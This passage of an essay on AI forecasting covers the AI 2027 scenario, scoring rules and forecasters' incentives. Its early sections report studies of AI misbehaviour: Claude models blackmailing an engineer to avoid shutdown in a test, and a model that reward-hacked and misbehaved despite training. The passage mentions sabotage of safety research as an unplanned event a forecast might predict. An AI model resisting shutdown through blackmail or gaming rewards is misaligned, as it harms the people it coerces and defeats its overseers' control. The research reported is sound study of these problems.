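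What people write about AI clearly affected these models. But adding stories about AI behaving badly did little harm, and none in new situations, while adding stories about AI behaving well helped a great deal. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on the unchanged text. The researchers suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour it has already learned to recognise.

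*AI 2027* is also tiny compared with the documents they added, which came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A 50,000-word scenario would be roughly 70,000 tokens, so it would take nearly 80,000 copies to match them. Reviews and arguments about the scenario add to its influence, but probably not by that much.

The same documents had less effect on a larger model. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 of the good stories, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. The three differed as expected on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, though by less. After OpenAI had trained the copies to reason, the good and bad stories made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or on tasks where the models acted as agents, and on some tests the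 model trained on the bad stories behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden any effect of the stories.

Anthropic found a larger effect when it studied why its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test where they were about to be shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame this mainly on gaps in safety training, which had hardly covered situations where the model acts as an agent. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a similar test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

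The experiment shows that good stories and documents can help, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. To test that, researchers would have to remove the science fiction from the pretraining text and see whether the blackmail stopped. The two companies may have gotten different results because they used different documents. Anthropic's documents explained the character and principles it wanted Claude to have, while OpenAI's mostly described an AI choosing one action over another.

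A model can also learn to state a belief without that belief preventing bad behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a high score, was compatible with being a well-behaved AI. They hoped that if the model learned to cheat, it would not start behaving badly in other ways. The model defended the belief even in a debate, but still behaved badly in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better.

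The *AI 2027* team answered this version of the charge in the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. They argue that post-training influences a model's behavior more than pretraining does, and that their own writing is "a drop in the ocean". In an earlier Anthropic experiment they cite, a model trained on invented reports of Claude cheating became more likely to cheat, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. They add that companies could remove such stories from the training text if the danger turned out to be real. Kokotajlo, speaking to jasmi.news, compared the problem to raccoons living in a moon rocket. You should take them out, he said, but you still shouldn't get on the rocket.

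He is right that nobody should trust an AI whose loyalty depends on which stories it has read. But *AI 2027* itself describes a company that keeps using an AI it has good reason to distrust, so the team can't assume that real companies will be careful. A commenter under the team's post pointed out that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation that post-training didn't cover, and Anthropic later gave much the same explanation for the blackmail. The team's stronger argument is that its own contribution is small, since one more story adds very little to what people have already written about dangerous machines.

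### How to find out which way the effect runs

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. American shares fell so sharply that the share prices of AI companies can't show how investors reacted to the forecast.

An experiment with investors and legislators' staff would be more informative. Researchers could randomly give each person one of four briefings, which put AGI either three or fifteen years away and either did or didn't describe it as dangerous. They could then record how much the investors put into AI companies over the next two years, and which bills the staff worked on. b would probably be positive if the earlier date mostly led to more investment, and negative if it mostly led to restrictions on AI development. Comparing the briefings that do and don't mention danger would also show whether a warning makes people more careful or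 just makes AI sound more impressive.

Survey researchers already use parts of this design. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, randomly assigns people to different videos and information, then records their stated beliefs and whether they sign up for training in new skills. But the participants are members of the public, who have little direct influence on when AGI arrives.

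Briefing people one at a time could also miss much of the effect, because people often react to one another, as a bank's customers do when they see a queue outside. Researchers could instead brief whole legislatures, for example in 25 randomly chosen American states, and compare their AI laws with those of the other 25. Investors would be harder to study this way, because much of the money for the most advanced AI comes from too few companies and funds to divide into comparable groups.

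## How to tell a forecast from advocacy

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that anyone can separate a forecast from its author's aims. Recht (2026) writes in *Beyond the Forecast* that forecasters have to say what they believe about the world and what they value in the futures they imagine. They also choose what to count and how to score it, and he thinks these choices mostly determine the result. According to jasmi.news, he says similarly that people who design expert surveys word the questions to suit their own goals.

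Kokotajlo thinks a forecast differs from advocacy in that it tries to predict what will happen. He told jasmi.news that *AI 2027* does entertain and frighten people, but that his team chose its events because they seemed likely. Other people can check its dates against what actually happens.

Recht is right that people's values influence which questions they ask, but values needn't influence the answers. A man may have a mole tested because he is afraid of cancer, but his fear won't change what the laboratory finds. But AGI forecasts depend much more on judgement than biopsies do, so hopes and fears can affect them more easily.

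The best evidence for his view of surveys comes from a 2023 AI Impacts poll of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, though one might expect them to be fairly close because occupations consist of tasks. A campaigner could quote either date as the expert view.

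AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey partly by comparing its response rate with the 4% rate of a larger rival survey. A higher response rate may make the sample more representative, but it doesn't fix problems with the wording. A stronger defence is that AI Impacts published both dates, since people who only wanted to make AGI look close would have had no reason to ask the second question.

### Forecasts built from companies' plans

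In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He says they are collections of what engineers, executives and investors want to build, and that investors then give the companies trillions of dollars to build it, so he isn't impressed when some of it appears.

*The Reverent in the Right* (2026) says that Anthropic's 2021 pitch already included automated coding, and that many of the predictions in *AI 2027* had come true before it was published. One prediction that failed was that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026, led by Nvidia.

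But companies often fail to do what they plan, so someone who says that a plan will succeed, and when, is still making a forecast. Recht himself writes that the AI critics he recommends wouldn't have expected automated coding to work so well, and that OpenAI didn't seem to expect it in 2016 either.

His argument does suggest a useful test, which is to compare forecasters with someone who copies the companies' announced dates. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and *AI 2027* has been slightly early too, so it hasn't clearly done better than copying those dates so far. It would deserve more credit for predicting events that no company planned, such as a model sabotaging safety research.

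### Two endings and one choice

One forum writer calls *AI 2027* an advocacy document, whatever its authors say. Readers click a green button for a good ending or a red button for a bad one. In the good ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight. The story is detailed enough for a reader like the vice-president to imagine himself doing the same. The writer means this partly as praise, and wants more researchers to put a persuasive story first and the supporting research on a second page.

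A footnote in *AI 2027*, quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *se gyges response to ai 2027*, denies mixing prediction with recommendation and adds that the authors hope the story won't come true. That hope doesn't help to tell a forecast from advocacy, because someone campaigning for a slowdown would share it.

Kokotajlo gave jasmi.news a better answer. He said the two endings were the start of a tree of scenarios, and that seeing more branches would stop readers from thinking any one future was certain.

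*AI 2027* has one ending in which a slowdown works and one in which a race leads to disaster. It doesn't cover a slowdown that fails or a race that ends well. Someone who thought that racing carried a 70% risk of disaster and slowing down carried 60% could have written the same two endings. The story encourages readers to favour a slowdown without estimating how much it would help. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it doesn't show that the forecast was adjusted to produce this effect.

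### Scoring a probability

A claim with a date is more useful than a vague one because anyone can check it once the date passes. But a promoter may not mind being wrong in five years if the money comes this year. A date alone also doesn't show whether the forecaster was certain or saw a one-in-five chance. Forecasters who give probabilities make this clear, and other people can score them.

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025), a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

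Squaring the gap discourages exaggeration. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of online notes on forecasting, contrasts this approach with a simpler rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects 0.52 points (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) for saying so, but 0.6 points for claiming to be certain.

Under the Brier score, honesty is the best policy. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and publishes q, her expected penalty is

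p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from her uncertainty about the future, and she can't reduce it by publishing a different number. The second is the added penalty for misreporting her belief, which is zero only if q equals p. The table shows her expected penalty if she believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030.

| What she publishes | Expected penalty | Cost of exaggerating |
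|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Scoring deters her from publishing 50% only if she cares more about avoiding the extra 0.09 than about the attention she would gain. Most people won't, unless their money or reputation depends on the score.

The deterrent is also weak when there is only one question. If she publishes 50%, her penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If she publishes her actual estimate of 20%, it is 0.04 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030 and 0.64 if it does. She therefore believes she has a one-in-five chance of getting a better score by exaggerating.

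Small probabilities are even easier to inflate. Someone who believes that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, but publishes 10%, multiplies the stated risk by five for an expected Brier score penalty of only 0.0064. The forecast also couldn't be scored if extinction happened, because no one would be alive to score it.

Good forecasting scores don't prove understanding, as Recht (2026) argues in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over a few years the forecasts will match how often it rained, but they will never help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

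### What forecasters gain from boldness

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in expert forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that the more famous ones tended to be less accurate.

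In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner explain that many forecasts have purposes other than accuracy. A forecast can serve these purposes well even if it is wrong. Banks hire famous pundits to impress wealthy clients, activists describe coming horrors to make people act, and some audiences mainly want to hear that they were right all along.

Economists have found similar incentives in their own profession. In 1999, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum compared American forecasters by type of employer. Those at banks and industrial companies stayed fairly close to the consensus, while independent forecasters, who had more to gain from publicity, strayed further from it.

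In a 2010 paper, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that the forecasters with the largest number of correct extreme predictions in *Wall Street Journal* surveys had poor records overall. Someone who keeps predicting extreme events will eventually get one right, and may become famous for it. Readers should therefore ask to see all of a forecaster's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

Honest authors benefit from attention too. One reader defended the title *AI 2027* by saying that the alternatives would have attracted less attention. That may be true, but it is also why readers should look up the authors' probabilities before relying on the title.

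### Predictions and recommendations

Separating predictions from recommendations helps people who accept a forecast but have different priorities. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist might weigh the same security risks differently. But an author can easily fake this separation by publishing a frightening forecast and then proposing the remedy in a separate piece soon after.

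Policymakers also need to know what a policy would change, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how the future would differ under different choices. AI systems might eventually help. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

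Even accurate answers to conditional questions can mislead. Suppose AI is hard to control in 30 of 100 possible worlds. In those 30, a slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. The other 70 have no risk. Governments notice warning signs, so they slow AI development in 80% of the dangerous worlds but only 10% of the safe ones.

| | Worlds | Expected catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
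| Governments slow down | 24 dangerous + 7 safe = 31 | 24 × 20% = 4.8 | 15% |
| Governments don't slow down | 6 dangerous + 63 safe = 69 | 6 × 40% = 2.4 | 3.5% |

A forecaster could truthfully say that catastrophe is over four times as likely if governments slow AI development, even though slowing it halves the risk in every scenario where there is any. This can happen if governments are more likely to slow development when AI is dangerous. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home, partly because they were already ill.

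To help governments decide whether to slow AI development, a forecaster has to estimate what would happen in the same world with and without a slowdown. Nobody can fully score that estimate, because governments will choose only one of the two options.

### Interests, revisions and rivals

When forecasters disclose a financial interest, readers know where to look for bias, but they may not correct for it enough. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

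Sarma and colleagues would prefer forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but this can be difficult, even in their own work. They disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of their first draft, though human researchers directed the work and checked the facts.

Honest forecasters should also revise in both directions. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and thinks there is an even chance that next month's evidence will raise her estimate to 30%, she should expect it to fall to 10% otherwise. If she expected it to rise on average, she should have raised it already. The *AI 2027* team does well here, since it moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans quarterly updates.

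But a forecast date can slip for innocent reasons. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 33% chance of arriving from 2028 to 2030, so her median was 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, 80 percentage points of her original forecast remain, and her new median is the year in which the running total from 2028 reaches 40. The total is only 33 by the end of 2030, so her median moves past 2030 even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

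A forecaster may also revise her dates because everyone else in the field is moving toward earlier ones, and find reasons afterwards. The revision is more convincing if she said beforehand what evidence would change her mind. Similarly, a model supports a conclusion only if other plausible inputs would have produced a different one. The model published with *AI 2027* did poorly on this test, but its successor did better, since it moved Kokotajlo's own dates later.

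Inviting rival scenarios takes little effort, so the invitation alone proves little, but it can produce useful replies. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt calls the predictions in *AI 2027* "way off". He had imagined gloating about this at Christmas 2027, then realised it wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions first. If he and the *AI 2027* team made different predictions about the same things, readers can compare their accuracy.

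### Five texts compared

The table applies these tests to five of the main texts. It leaves out revision, which depends on what an author does after publication.

| Test | *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Mechanize essay | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and probabilities | Neither | No date for full automation | Dates, with the odds mostly in words | Both, though the odds are mostly in supporting papers | Five to ten years for most medical cures |
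| Recommendations kept apart | No | No | No | Mostly | No, it is openly a proposal |
| Interests disclosed | On his firm's website | Ends with a hiring notice | Fund launched openly | Authors' backgrounds on the site | Obvious from his job |
| Rival scenarios invited | No, it has a section called "The Enemy" | No | No | Yes, with prizes | Asks rivals to cooperate |
| Inputs that could change the conclusion | None | Few, since any delay fits the theory | Growth in computing power and better algorithms | Some, but the model wasn't the source of 2027 | The pace of AI research |

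*AI 2027* does best of the five, which makes it the easiest to prove wrong. That doesn't make its scenario right or remove the problem with its two endings.

Andreessen's manifesto does worst, but he wrote it to change people's attitudes and didn't present it as a forecast. Calling it a dishonest prediction would be unfair, though citing it as evidence about the future is a misuse. Amodei's essay is also plainly advocacy, but a reader can reject his three steps and still take seriously what he says about the speed of AI research.

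The Mechanize essay and *Situational Awareness* are harder to judge because the advice in each depends on its forecast. Aschenbrenner at least gives readers numbers to check. If computing power stops growing threefold a year, his cases for AGI by 2027 and for a government project both get weaker. Barnett and colleagues say full automation is coming sooner or later, so it is hard to see what could happen in the next decade to change their advice.

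### Good forecasters with a cause

Advocates can be good forecasters. They may have studied the subject for longer than anyone neutral, and Todd and Kokotajlo both have decent forecasting records. Their accuracy is a reason to trust their next forecast on a similar subject, but a much weaker reason to accept the policies they recommend. A climate scientist can predict warming accurately and still be wrong about whether a carbon tax would do more good than new nuclear plants.

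More evidence may not settle such arguments. Recht cites the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who thinks that scientists with opposing motives will keep finding new things to dispute as the data accumulate. Superforecasters and AI experts did not converge after months of discussion, which fits his view. But people who never settle their policy disputes can still agree on whether a model passed a test by December.

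A neutral-looking list of forecasts can be harder to judge than open advocacy. *AI and Its Consequences* gives dated predictions with probabilities, such as an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The list would pass most of the tests above, but the writers say they chose questions that might help readers picture AI really changing everything.

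They deserve credit for saying so, because no scoring rule would have revealed it. If someone makes 100 honest forecasts, half about rapid change and half about stalled products and slow adoption, and publishes only the first half, the published numbers can all be right and still give readers a lopsided picture. One solution would be to let an opponent choose half the questions.

Questions can also mislead by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would later pick a given description of AI progress as the best fit. It first reported the answers as probabilities, then revised its summary, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. Someone who is sure that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" expects most of the panel to choose something else, which is very different from giving rapid progress a 20% chance.

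Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* gives the related example of prediction markets that pay out on a technicality nobody thought they were betting on. Forecasters in such a market can be well calibrated about the technicality but still tell readers nothing about the question readers cared about.

### What entitles anyone to believe a claim about AI's future

Recht would rather people imagine what might happen and plan for it. He points out that nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, but knowing roughly how often earthquakes happen helps people write building codes. That knowledge is also a probabilistic forecast, however, based on a long record of past earthquakes. There is no such record for AGI, so planners have to rely more on judgement about which dangers deserve the money.

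In *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) thinks people no longer share any way of judging AI forecasts. He borrows the philosophers' term "warrant" for whatever entitles someone to regard a claim as true. For decades, Moore's law gave people a common idea of what computers would be able to do. People also had a shared sense of which economic forecasts were plausible, and in 2016 Donald Trump's promise of 4% growth seemed wild. Now Elon Musk predicts growth of 100% a year or more, and Anthropic's figure of 15% seems moderate.

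Gilman complains that leaders gain status from such claims when they should lose credibility. He is probably right that people now face very few consequences for making wild predictions. But he exaggerates when he says there is no consensus at all. Every group in the survey by Karger and colleagues, for example, had a median forecast of about 2.5% for American growth.

He also says that neither 15% nor 100% growth will happen, without giving a probability or much of a reason. He could have argued that no large, rich economy has ever grown at 15% for long. That would give his claim some support, though less if AI can do nearly all work, because no past economy has had machines like that.

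Dan Williams offers a more useful approach, because he separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He counts himself a "responsible" sceptic, one who accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. He also rejects the idea that the people predicting superintelligence are charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a technology that didn't work. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

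He still thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within a few years, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if superintelligence is coming that soon as if it isn't. Her odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, so she should now put the chance at about 17%. She can still say it probably won't happen, but that chance is high enough to take seriously.

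Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the predicted speed and scale, and don't show that AI research will never be automated. If the sceptics are right about the speed, governments may gain a decade or two to prepare, but they would still have to decide who controls the systems and how people will earn a living.

Sceptics should also say what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two working weeks is about 80 hours. If the time horizons METR measures keep growing at their recent pace, public models will reach that in less than six months, although only at a 50% success rate and on tasks tidier than most real projects. A sceptic who thinks those differences matter could name a harder test before anyone knows the result.
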